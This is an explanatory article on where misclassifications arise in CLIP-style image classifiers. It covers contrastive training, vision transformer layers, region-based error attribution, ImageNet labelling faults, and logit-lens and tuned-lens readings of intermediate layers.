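# Where and how misclassifications arise across the layers of CLIP-style image classifiers

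## How does a CLIP-style model classify an image?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It maps images and short texts to vectors in a shared space, where an image should lie close to a text that describes it. To classify an image, a user supplies a list of class names, and the model picks the name whose vector is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the user needs no labelled examples. Many later models follow the same design, and systems that segment images, generate them or answer questions about them build on CLIP-style encoders.

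CLIP-style models still make many mistakes. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) lists an accuracy of 68.3% for one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models and 85.0% for the largest SigLIP 2 model. In many errors, the model picks a class that resembles the right one, such as the wrong breed of corgi. Finding where in the network such an error forms requires some knowledge of how the network turns pixels into a label.

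### Two encoders and a contrastive loss

A CLIP-style model consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries, often 512. To compare an image with a text, the model scales both embeddings to length 1 and takes their dot product. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between −1 and 1.

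*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Each training step takes a batch of n pairs and computes all n × n cosines between image and caption embeddings. For each image, the loss function treats the n captions as options, of which only the image's own caption is correct. It does the same for each caption over the n images and averages the two results. Training adjusts both encoders so that true pairs get higher cosines than mismatched pairs in the same batch.

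For each image, the model therefore only has to reject the other captions in the batch. If the pairs come at random from the web, a corgi photo mostly meets captions about kitchens, cars and football, which the model can reject without knowing anything about corgi breeds. Large batches help somewhat, because they are more likely to contain a wrong caption that nearly fits. In *Perception Encoder*, a newer CLIP-style model from Meta, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) doubled the batch from about 32,000 to 64,000 pairs and gained 0.6 percentage points on ImageNet, though this also doubled the number of samples the model saw in training. The loss also assumes that only an image's own caption fits it, which is not always true, as Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*.

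### Inside the vision transformer

Some CLIP image encoders are convolutional networks, but most layer-by-layer research concerns the vision transformer, the architecture described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues. A vision transformer first cuts the image into squares called patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. Model names include the model's size and patch width, so ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer of "Base" size with 16-pixel patches. Base models have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, Large models have 24 layers and vectors of 1,024, and Huge models have 32 layers and vectors of 1,280.

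The model also adds one more vector, the class token, to the sequence. It starts as the same learned vector for every image, so it holds no information about the picture before the first layer. Any information it later holds about the picture must come from the patches. Most CLIP vision transformers use its final state as the summary of the image.

Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, here a small two-layer network). The attention block has several heads that work in parallel, 12 of them in a Base model. For each token, whether class or patch, a head computes weights over all the tokens, including that token itself, and these weights sum to one. The head multiplies every token by a learned matrix and adds up the results according to the weights. The MLP block then processes each token separately, so information passes between tokens only through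 attention. If a dog's tail occupies two patches, it can influence the label only if attention heads carry information about it from those patches to the class token, either directly or through other patches.

Both blocks add their output to the token and leave the old content in the sum:

token after attention = token + Attention(LayerNorm(tokens))

token after MLP = token after attention + MLP(LayerNorm(token after attention))

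LayerNorm, or layer normalisation, shifts and rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. The residual stream is the running vector that each block adds to. After the last layer, the model applies one more normalisation, and a learned projection matrix then maps the class token from the transformer's width into the space shared by images and texts. The output is the image embedding.

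Because each block only adds to the class token, the final class token equals its starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to split CLIP's image embedding into the direct contribution of each block. They split the attention terms further, by head and by image patch. The last normalisation uses a divisor that depends on the whole vector, but the terms still add up exactly if one computes the divisor for the full vector and then applies it to each term.

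### From embedding to label

For each class, the user puts the name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}" and runs it through the text encoder. Many evaluations use several templates and average the embeddings, as Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) did in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*; the wording can change the result. The model then computes

score of class c = scale × cosine(image embedding, text embedding of c)

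and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class c = exp(score of c) / sum of exp(score of k) over all classes k

The model learns the scale during training. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100, and OpenAI's *CLIP* code multiplies the cosines by 100.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a photo shows a Pembroke Welsh corgi and the user offers three labels.

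| Label | Cosine | Score at scale 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pembroke Welsh corgi | 0.27 | 27 | 73% |
| Cardigan Welsh corgi | 0.26 | 26 | 27% |
| Tabby cat | 0.18 | 18 | 0.01% |

A class that scores one point higher than another is e (about 2.7) times as probable, and one that scores nine points higher is about 8,000 times as probable, which effectively rules out the cat. The choice between the two corgis depends on a cosine difference of 0.01, or about 0.6° of angle.

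A cosine of 0.27 is normal for a correct match in CLIP. *Modest-Align* (2025) gives CLIP scores for the image-caption pairs of four datasets, and most lie between 0.20 and 0.40. The average for COCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions, is 0.30. For pairs that do not match, *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) puts the typical cosine at about 0.1. Even good matches stay far from 1 because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation researchers call the modality gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews several explanations, including that each untrained encoder already confines its outputs to a narrow cone and that contrastive training fails to bring the two cones together. The gap matters less for classification than one might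 expect, because classification depends on the difference between two cosines with the same image.

That difference, times the scale, is the margin:

margin = score of the right class − score of the wrong class that competes with it

In the corgi example, the margin is 27 − 26 = 1. A positive margin means that the right class scores higher than its rival. If the two corgi cosines were swapped, the margin would be −1 and the model would give the wrong breed a probability of 73%. The scale affects the probabilities but cannot change the sign of the margin. At a scale of 50, the leading corgi would have a probability of about 62%.

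When the image and text embeddings are scaled to length one, the margin can also be written as scale × (image embedding) · (text embedding of the right class − text embedding of the wrong class). The choice between the two classes therefore depends only on where the image embedding lies along the direction from one text embedding to the other. Since the image embedding is a sum of contributions from the blocks, each block raises or lowers the margin by a definite amount.

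Real margins are often of this size. In OpenAI's published example, CLIP chooses among 100 labels for a small image and gives 65.31% to "snake" and 12.29% to "turtle", a score gap of about 1.7 points, or 0.017 in cosine. Smaller gaps are easier to reverse. In *Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP further, partly on its own predicted labels, and tracked how often an image's predicted label switched from one pass through the data to the next. The switches were concentrated among classes with similar meanings. Liu and colleagues attribute them to images near the boundary between two classes, where a small change in the embedding can change which class is nearest.

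### Supervised vision transformers and SigLIP

Much of what researchers know about the layers of vision transformers comes from models without a text encoder. A supervised vision transformer has the same patches, class token and blocks, but it learns to predict labels from a fixed list. Instead of text embeddings, it has a learned matrix with one row of weights per class. A class's score is the dot product of its row with the final class token, usually plus a constant.

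CLIP's text embeddings act as the rows of a class matrix, much like the rows in a supervised classifier's readout. In the supervised model, training on labels shapes each row to separate its class from the others on the list. CLIP's text encoder instead produces its rows from names alone, and nothing in the original training requires them to fit the particular classes that a user later chooses. Liu and colleagues argue that the resulting boundaries can be misaligned with the clusters that the images form. A supervised model and a CLIP-style model may therefore fail on the same pair of breeds for different reasons.

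SigLIP, a CLIP-style model from Google, uses a different loss from the original CLIP. Zhai and colleagues replaced the comparison across the batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-text pair about whether the text belongs to the image. The score is scale × cosine + bias, where the bias is a learned constant, and a sigmoid converts the score into the probability of a match. *BiCLIP* (2026) explains that people typically still apply a softmax to the scores of all classes when they classify images with SigLIP. The bias is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the margin and the definition above still applies.

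The original SigLIP image encoders have no class token, so methods that follow the class token from layer to layer can't be used on them. Instead, a separate attention layer at the end pools the patch tokens into one vector. Tschannen and colleagues kept this design in SigLIP 2. Meta's Perception Encoder also pools by attention, but Bolya and colleagues kept the class token as one of the inputs because it helped their smaller models.

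A finding about patch tokens needs to be checked in each model it is applied to, because it can fail in another model family even when the architecture is the same. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) treated individual patch tokens from late layers as if they were the final class token and scored them for the correct class. Patches on the object scored higher than patches on the background in 98.4% of images for a standard supervised ViT-B/16, but in 2.0% for OpenAI's CLIP-B/16. The training objective alone does not determine the result, since the figure for DeiT-S/16, another supervised model, was 1.4%.

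### What "where the error arises" can mean

Suppose a CLIP-style model labels the Pembroke corgi a Cardigan corgi. The question of where in the network the error arises can mean at least three things, which require different experiments.

To find the layer at which the right class stops leading, researchers need class scores for layers before the last. They can get these, for example, by applying the final readout to an earlier state of the class token (the logit lens). The scores show the order of events, but the layer at which the wrong class, Cardigan, overtakes the right one, Pembroke, may not be the source of the error. It may only pass on the effect of something that happened earlier.

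The margin does not show where the network loses the information that separates the breeds, because it measures the image along only one direction. The distinction may survive in directions that the text embeddings miss, or in patch tokens that the class token never uses. Char and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they trained CLIP models with text encoders of different sizes. For most image encoders, a text encoder beyond a certain size lowered zero-shot accuracy, while classifiers trained directly on the image features did not get worse. The image features were still as useful, but classifying them with the text embeddings had become less accurate. Information can also be easier to use in the middle of the network than at its end. Bolya and colleagues found that the best features of their model for tasks such as object detection and depth estimation lay in intermediate layers, at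 a different depth for each task. This shows that late layers can obscure information, but not that they obscure differences between breeds, because those tasks depend on location and geometry.

Direct contributions only partly show which part of the network causes the wrong choice. They identify the blocks that added the Cardigan's advantage to the class token, but Gandelsman and colleagues note that their decomposition leaves out indirect effects, in which one block changes the input to later blocks. An early head may add almost nothing to the margin itself and still cause the error. To establish that, a researcher has to change the head's output and see whether the label changes.

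Different methods of locating an error can give different answers for the same photograph. Pembroke corgis usually have a short tail or none, and Cardigans a long one. In a hypothetical 12-layer model, a head in layer 4 should spread information about the hindquarters to neighbouring patches, but fails to on a photo of a tailless Pembroke. The late layers, which write the breed into the class token, then have little evidence of the breed, and the Cardigan score overtakes the Pembroke score at layer 11. The patches at the rear of the dog still encode the missing tail in the last layer. Class scores computed at each layer would point to layer 11, a classifier trained on the rear patches would detect the missing tail at every layer, and repairing the output of the layer 4 head would correct the label.

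## Which wrong labels does CLIP choose?

When OpenAI's CLIP mislabels an ImageNet photo, the support for the wrong label usually comes from an object in the picture rather than the background. In almost half of the errors, the wrong class also looks like the right one. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports both findings, mainly for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. In one of its examples, the model labels a chimpanzee as a siamang, a large black gibbon, even though the support for "siamang" comes from the animal's face, where a person would also look. The paper's figures are uncertain because the method puts each error in a single category and many ImageNet labels are wrong.

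### Tracing a label to regions of the image

The method starts from the patch tokens. Agarwal and colleagues sort the patch tokens of an image into groups with k-means clustering, which puts similar vectors together. Patches on an ape's face might form one group and the leaves behind it another. They then run the image through the encoder again, once for each group, with that group blocked. Before an attention head turns its scores into weights, they set the scores for the blocked patches to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero. They do this in every head of every layer, so the class token receives nothing from those patches. The importance of a group is the resulting loss of similarity to a class name:

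drop for a group = cosine with the full image − cosine with the group blocked

Dividing each drop by the sum of all drops gives a map of importance across the image. In an invented example, blocking the face lowers the cosine with "siamang" from 0.27 to 0.20, a drop of 0.07, and the drops for all other groups add up to 0.03. The face then gets 70% of the importance.

Many older methods black out or blur parts of the picture, which can disturb the model in ways unrelated to the missing content. Blocking attention doesn't change the pixels. To test their maps, Agarwal and colleagues replaced pixels with noise, starting with the highest-ranked, about 0.5% of the image at a time, until half the image was replaced. If a map is right, accuracy should fall quickly, giving a small area under the accuracy curve. On ImageNet the area was 0.18, against 0.25 for the best older method, so the maps find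 regions that affect the model's predictions.

For errors, however, they computed the maps only for the predicted class. A face that adds 0.07 to the cosine with "siamang" may add just as much to the cosine with "chimpanzee", leaving the margin between them unchanged. The map therefore shows which regions support "siamang", but not which ones made it score higher than "chimpanzee".

### Object-driven and background-driven errors

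Agarwal and colleagues sorted the errors by comparing each map with outlines of the foreground and the background. An error is object-driven if its map mainly overlaps the foreground and background-driven if it mainly overlaps the background. The outlines came from GroundedSAM, a system that finds and outlines the things named in a text prompt. On 12,419 ImageNet photos that already had outlines, GroundedSAM's outlines had an average overlap of 0.93 out of 1 with the existing ones.

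They applied this to ImageNet and to CounterAnimals, a set of animal photos in 45 classes. They also built their own set, COVAR, from 50 photos in each of 33 ImageNet classes, using an image-editing model to place each object in 20 different backgrounds. Further edits changed the viewpoint or made the object smaller. The table gives shares of the model's errors, not of all images. The last column is the share that remains after subtracting the other two.

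| Test images | Background-driven | Object-driven, similar classes | Other object-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.1% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| CounterAnimals | 6.7% | 60.4% | 32.9% |
| COVAR, new backgrounds | 15.6% | 43.7% | 40.7% |
| COVAR, smaller objects | 33.9% | 23.7% | 42.4% |

An object-driven error can come from an object other than the one the correct label names. The GroundedSAM prompt contained the class name and "foreground objects", so that the outlines would include other prominent objects. In one photo the support for the wrong label came from a bucket, and in another from a squirrel. The last column probably contains many such cases, along with errors from written words in the picture, class names with two meanings, and visible differences that barely change CLIP's embedding. In one background-driven error, the wrong label was "croquet ball" and its support came from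 a grassy field.

CounterAnimals splits its photos into an easy and a hard set according to CLIP's accuracy, and its creators meant the hard set to test the effect of unusual backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues found that CLIP mislabels 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones, but that backgrounds cause a similar share of the errors in each set (6.2% and 7.3%). By these figures, background-driven errors account for only about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two error rates. Most of the extra errors in the hard set must have another cause, such as an odd pose or a closely related species.

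Backgrounds matter more to CLIP than an error count shows, because the count leaves out photos where the background supports the right answer. This is common in ordinary photos, which mostly show things in their usual surroundings. In one CounterAnimals photo, CLIP correctly chose "water ouzel", a bird that lives along streams, with support from the water. When the edits put objects against unusual backgrounds, the share of errors driven by the background rose, and for small objects it exceeded the share of errors between similar classes. CLIP recognised an African elephant on a railway track, but chose "freight car" when the elephant was smaller. It also labelled a barn spider on a beach as a crab.

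Backgrounds can also contribute to errors that look purely object-driven. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photos and filled the gaps to match the surroundings. Six models, including CLIP ViT-B/16, still chose the missing object's class out of 1,000 in 13.3% of cases on average. When they were wrong, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one. A forest may thus raise the scores of several ape classes at once, and the animal's face may then determine which of them the model chooses. If the model wrongly chooses "siamang" because of the face, the error counts as object-driven, although the forest also raised that class's score.

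### Similar looks, similar meanings, shared scenes

To count errors between similar classes, Agarwal and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4o, the names of the right and the predicted class and asked whether the two look similar or different. GPT-4o did not see the photo. A pair such as chimpanzee and siamang therefore counts as similar even if a particular photo shows the difference plainly, and an error between two usually distinct classes counts as different even if an odd angle makes them look the same. GPT-4o also had to answer with one word, so it could not indicate degrees of similarity. Agarwal and colleagues do not report checking these answers against human judgements. The 46.6% is best read as a rough estimate of how often CLIP confuses classes that usually look alike.

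Language models learn about classes largely from text, so GPT-4o may also have confused similar looks with similar meanings. Classes with similar meanings often look alike, as the two apes do, but not always. Analog and digital clocks are both clocks, but a round dial with hands looks little like a row of glowing digits. Conversely, sunscreen and body paint have different uses, but either can appear in a photo as white cream on skin, and a viewer may need to see the beach or the festival in the background to tell them apart.

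Two classes can also be linked because they appear in the same scenes. Anemone fish live among sea anemones, and both are ImageNet classes. They differ in appearance and meaning, but a photo of one usually contains the other. If CLIP chooses "sea anemone" for a photo labelled "anemone fish", it may have recognised the anemone correctly. In contrast, the photo of the elephant on the railway track contained no freight car. The track alone seems to have led CLIP to choose "freight car", presumably because tracks and trains often appear together in training images.

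Bersch and colleagues offer some evidence that the distinction between looks and meaning matters for recognition. They pasted objects into backgrounds from other classes' photos and measured the distance between the object's class and the background's class using the class weights of ten supervised image classifiers. Two classes are close if their rows of weights point in similar directions. Across 35 models, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairs to the most distant, and CLIP followed the same pattern. When they instead measured distance with CLIP's text embeddings or with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, the curves of accuracy against distance had different shapes, so distance in meaning does not predict the errors in the same way. The classifier weights are not a pure measure of looks, though, because the classifiers learned them from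 whole photos, including backgrounds.

### How many errors are faults in the labels?

ImageNet's makers collected candidate photos for each class from the web and asked crowd workers to confirm that the named object was present. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) explains that the workers saw no alternative labels. Someone who had never compared two species of snake could easily confirm the wrong one, and a photo with several objects got the label of the class it was collected for.

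Several teams have since relabelled the 50,000 validation images used for testing. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent full relabelling, ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object from the 1,000 classes that a viewer would notice at once. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class or objects with more than one valid label, and 3.8% show nothing from any class. Earlier teams had found more than one valid label in 11.0% to 21.6% of images. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to more exhaustive labelling.

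One of their corrections shows how a faulty label can produce an apparent look-alike error. A snake photo was originally labelled "Saharan horned viper". The annotators traced the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled the snake as a sidewinder, an American species that non-experts can hardly tell from the horned viper. Under the original label, a model that recognised the sidewinder would have been marked wrong, and its answer would have been counted as a confusion between similar classes.

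The new labels remove only some of the errors of CLIP-style models. On the images with at least one valid class, a large SigLIP model scored 84.9% with the old labels and 87.9% with the new ones. About a fifth of its errors disappeared, partly because the new scoring accepts any valid label for an image with several. Volkov and colleagues also report that the model scored 92.9% on the 28,685 images that show a single class and whose old and new labels agree. Neither a wrong label nor a second labelled object can easily explain the roughly 2,000 errors on these images.

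Such before-and-after figures also show only the net change. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same SigLIP model's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.5% in an earlier relabelling of 625 classes. Its figures imply that about 8% of the images went from wrong to right, while about 4% went from right to wrong because the model had agreed with a faulty label. Some of the gain came from the scoring rule, which accepted any answer for the 4.3% of images without a valid class.

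For the share of errors that are really label faults, the most direct evidence comes from Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, who compared the answers of 103 classifiers with the ReImageNet labels. The share follows from three quantities:

share of errors with a wrong label = share of labels that are wrong × share of mislabelled images that the model misses / share of all images that it misses

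For ResNet-50, a supervised convolutional network, this gives 11.1% × 58.4% / 23.5%, or about 28%. On the other 41.6% of mislabelled images, the network's answer matched the faulty label and counted as correct. Among the supervised models, the share ranged from 18% for AlexNet to 42% for the most accurate model. The share rises with accuracy because better models make fewer real errors, while the faulty labels stay in the test. Guo fitted a curve to this trend that also predicted the results of 22 CLIP-style models, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. For a CLIP model with 68% accuracy, the curve predicts a share of about a quarter.

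Wrong ImageNet labels are much more common among CLIP's most persistent errors. Guo tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on 324 crops of each image, taken at different zooms and positions. For 3.3% of the images, CLIP did not predict the original label from any crop, and 53.6% of those labels were wrong. A researcher who chooses such images as clear examples of CLIP's failures will often be studying labeling errors in ImageNet.

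These shares are approximate because the relabellings also disagree with each other. Guo compared ReImageNet with ReaL, a 2020 relabelling in which people accepted or rejected classes proposed by models. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. But only about 3,000 of the roughly 9,900 labels judged wrong in at least one relabelling are judged wrong in both.

### Classes that overlap

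Relabelling single photos does not help when the classes overlap. ImageNet has one class for "tabby cat" and another for "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat and most dictionaries treat as a kind of tabby. The "tiger cat" class also contains South American wild cats and actual tigers, although tigers have their own class. Kisel and colleagues (2024) ran OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on the training images of these classes. It labelled 57.2% of the "tiger cat" images as tabby cats, 23.8% as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. They think the 23.8% is close to the real share of tigers in the class. If so, the model was right about most of those images. The tabby images often have no single right label. The classes "laptop" and "notebook" also overlap, and OpenCLIP labelled 44.6% of the laptops as notebooks.

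The 2024 analysis lists 151 classes that overlap, contain one another or usually appear together. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 73.5% on these and 86.6% on the rest. Part of the gap comes from how the list was made, since the search began with classes on which another model made many errors.

Wild animals are especially prone to these faults. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) examined ImageNet's 269 wild-animal classes with ecologists for *Bugs in the Data* and found that 11.5% lack a clear definition and 11.9% overlap with other classes. An expert checked four weasel-family classes for Kisel and colleagues and found that only one of the 50 validation images labelled "black-footed ferret" showed that species. Most showed domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. Labels are least trustworthy in fine-grained animal classes, which are also a natural place to look for a classifier's errors between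 similar classes.

### One error, several possible causes

Even with perfect labels, counting wrong answers would not show how the errors arose inside the network. When CLIP labels a chimpanzee "siamang", the encoder may have lost the details that distinguish the chimpanzee's face, or kept them without their affecting the label. Both cases count as an object-driven error between similar classes, and in both the support for "siamang" may come from the face. Agarwal and colleagues' maps cannot distinguish the two cases because their method blocks a group of patches in all layers at once.

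## How can a middle layer be read as a class prediction?

The simplest way to get class scores from a middle layer is to skip the later layers and apply the model's final readout directly to that layer's output. Researchers call this the logit lens, after the logits, the raw scores a model computes before the softmax. It needs no training and gives a full set of class scores at every layer. But scores from a middle layer are not always comparable with the final ones, and for single patches of a CLIP-style model, the results tend to be backwards.

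### From GPT-2 to CLIP

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist. The post examines GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For each position in the text, the largest GPT-2 carries a vector of 1,600 numbers through 48 layers. A matrix then turns the last vector into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vectors from earlier layers. The earliest readings were often nonsense, or at best words of the right part of speech, and later ones gradually approached the final prediction. For the text "model with 175", the reading at an earlier layer was "million", and the final prediction was a comma. The real text continues with "billion".

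In a supervised vision transformer, the class token takes the place of the text position and the class matrix takes the place of the vocabulary matrix. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) uses only the class token because training applies the readout to no other token. CLIP has no class matrix, but its text embeddings serve the same purpose, and *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) credits earlier work with showing that a logit lens can be built from them. The procedure has three steps:

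1. Run the image through the encoder and save the class token after layer l.
2. Apply the encoder's final layer normalisation and then its projection matrix, as if layer l were the last.
3. Take the cosine with the text embedding of each class name and multiply it by the model's scale.

As a formula, with z_l for the class token after layer l, P for the projection matrix and t_c for the text embedding of class c:

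score of class c at layer l = scale × cosine(P · LayerNorm(z_l), t_c)

At the last layer this gives the model's real scores, and at every layer it gives a margin between any two classes. The normalisation in step 2 matters because the projection matrix was trained only on normalised vectors.

The final vector equals the vector at layer l plus the sum of what the later blocks add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that the logit lens sets this sum to zero. A reading at layer 6 is therefore the output the model would give if layers 7 to 12 added nothing.

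Some papers use the name for a related calculation. *From What to How* (2025) compares the fixed direction of a CLIP component with a text embedding, which gives one score for all images instead of a prediction for each image.

### Following an image through the layers

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the logit lens to supervised vision transformers and needed a measure of how close a reading is to the right answer. They sort the classes from the highest score to the lowest and find the position of the right one:

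class identifiability = 1 − (position of the right class) / (number of classes)

Positions count from 0, so the right class scores 1 when it ranks first. At position 49 of 1,000, it scores 1 − 49/1,000 = 0.951, which is close to perfect even though 49 classes rank higher and the prediction is wrong. If the right class is Pembroke corgi and it ranks second, behind Cardigan corgi, the score is 0.999. The average score can show how the right class rises through the layers, but it barely changes when the model confuses two similar classes. Vilas and colleagues also report the share of tokens that score exactly 1, which does fall when the model makes such errors.

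For a confusion between two known classes, the margin is more informative. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model with 12 layers labels a Pembroke corgi a Cardigan, and that the logit lens gives these margins between the two breeds:

| Layer | Margin | Probability of the Pembroke if the two breeds are the only options |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.1 | 52% |
| 6 | +0.6 | 65% |
| 9 | +0.4 | 60% |
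| 12 | −1.0 | 27% |

The Pembroke is ahead at layer 9 and behind at layer 12, so the crossover layer is 10, 11 or 12. Layers 10 and 11 have to be read to find out which, because blocks do not change the margin by equal amounts. A straight line between the last two margins, which would reach zero just before layer 10, is therefore not enough. If the margin were −0.2 at layer 10 and +0.1 at layer 11, the crossover layer would be 12, because the wrong class has to stay ahead and the Pembroke would lead again at layer 11.

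The fall from +0.6 to +0.4 could occur even if layers 7 to 9 added no evidence for the Cardigan. A block may add a large vector that represents something else, such as the background. This makes the class token longer, so the normalisation scales it down, including the part that separates the two breeds.

The table also doesn't show whether the Pembroke ranked above all the other classes. At layer 3, the top class could be a teapot. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a different measure, the first layer at which the correct class ranks first among all classes. An image whose correct class ranks first at layer 6 can still end up with the wrong label.

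In real models, the class read from successive layers can also change from wrong to right. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024) gives an example from a supervised vision transformer processing a photo of a cat. The reading was "dog" just before block 9 and did not become "cat" until just before block 10.

### Why a reading can mislead

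Training fits the readout only to the last layer, and a middle layer may store its evidence in directions that the readout doesn't use, so the readout may not measure the same thing at layer 9 as at layer 12. The invented example therefore doesn't establish that the network had recognised the Pembroke by layer 6 and that something in the last three layers overturned this.

Suppose that only two numbers in the class token matter and that the readout takes the first as the margin between the breeds. At layer 9 the first number is +0.4, but it encodes the brightness of the grass. The second number encodes the evidence about the breed, and its value of −1.0 favours the Cardigan. A block in layer 10 then adds −1.4 to the first number and +1.4 to the second, which swaps them. The evidence favours the Cardigan at both layers, and layer 10 only moves it to the place that the readout uses. But the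 logit lens margin goes from +0.4 at layer 9 to −1.0 at layer 10, which looks like a change of answer.

The 2020 post describes an extreme case, a model that rotates its vectors in every layer before doing anything else. It could compute the same outputs as GPT-2, yet the logit lens would not work on it. The post gives two reasons why real models don't behave this way. Each block adds to a vector instead of replacing it, so it is easiest for the network to keep the same coordinates. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both are tendencies, and their strength varies between models.

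Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's results differ greatly among language models. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the word the model had just received rather than a guess at the next one. They also found that how the vectors vary across inputs drifts steadily with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer.

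The readings can also favour some answers regardless of the input. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities over many texts and compared the averages at each layer with those of the final output. The difference was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

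In CLIP, such a bias must exist before the first layer. The class token there is identical for all images, so the logit lens ranks the classes in the same order for every image. A researcher can check for the bias at later layers by averaging the margin over photos of unrelated things. If photos of kettles and bridges also average +0.4 at layer 9, then the corgi's +0.4 is not evidence that the network had recognised a Pembroke.

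A low score doesn't mean that the information is missing. In one of the 2020 examples, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, but the word ranked first only in the last few layers. The model must have carried it through the middle layers in a form that the readout did not pick up. Conversely, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, later layers may overwrite a top-ranked answer. The logit lens by itself cannot show which parts of a vector the later layers use, because it changes nothing in the network.

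### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to convert the vectors of each layer into the coordinates of the last layer before applying the readout. Their method, the tuned lens, learns a matrix A_l and a vector b_l for each layer. Written for CLIP, the reading becomes

score of class c at layer l = scale × cosine(P · LayerNorm(A_l · z_l + b_l), t_c)

In the example with two numbers, the learned matrix could swap them back. The vector b_l represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero.

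Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only A_l and b_l, to bring the probabilities at layer l as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. The target is the model's own answer, not the true label, so for the mislabelled corgi it is mostly "Cardigan". Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training wouldn't push the lens to learn things the model hasn't learned.

On language models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and came closer to the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions whose removal from the vectors changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions inside the model. At layer 18 of one Pythia model, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, where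 1 would mean that the directions had the same order of importance for both.

Belrose and colleagues also applied the tuned lens to three language models that were given a classification task and worked examples with wrong answers. In all three, predictions read from an early layer were more accurate than the final output, which was no better than chance.

The method's obvious drawback is that the lenses must be trained. A full set for a language model took under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors. For a Base-size CLIP model, each layer would need a 768 × 768 matrix, or about 590,000 numbers. Data might be a bigger obstacle. Belrose and colleagues trained on about 66 million tokens of text, each of which served as an example. An image has only one class token, so each example for CLIP would require a whole image, though fewer examples may be enough. The probabilities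 that CLIP assigns also depend on the class names the user supplies, so a lens trained to match them would be tied to one list of classes.

The training target can also make an error seem to arise too early. Suppose a model often mislabels Pembrokes with a certain coat as Cardigans. The tuned lens can learn to give "Cardigan" as soon as the coat is detectable, even if the network determines the breed several layers later. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the learned conversion can hide intermediate steps in this way, and cite evidence that the tuned lens skips more of them than the logit lens does.

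It therefore helps to use both. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final answer, so if it still favours the Pembroke at layer 9, a change of coordinates is unlikely to explain the late reversal. If it favours the Cardigan from layer 6 on, the network may already have settled on the wrong breed, or the lens may be predicting an error that has yet to happen.

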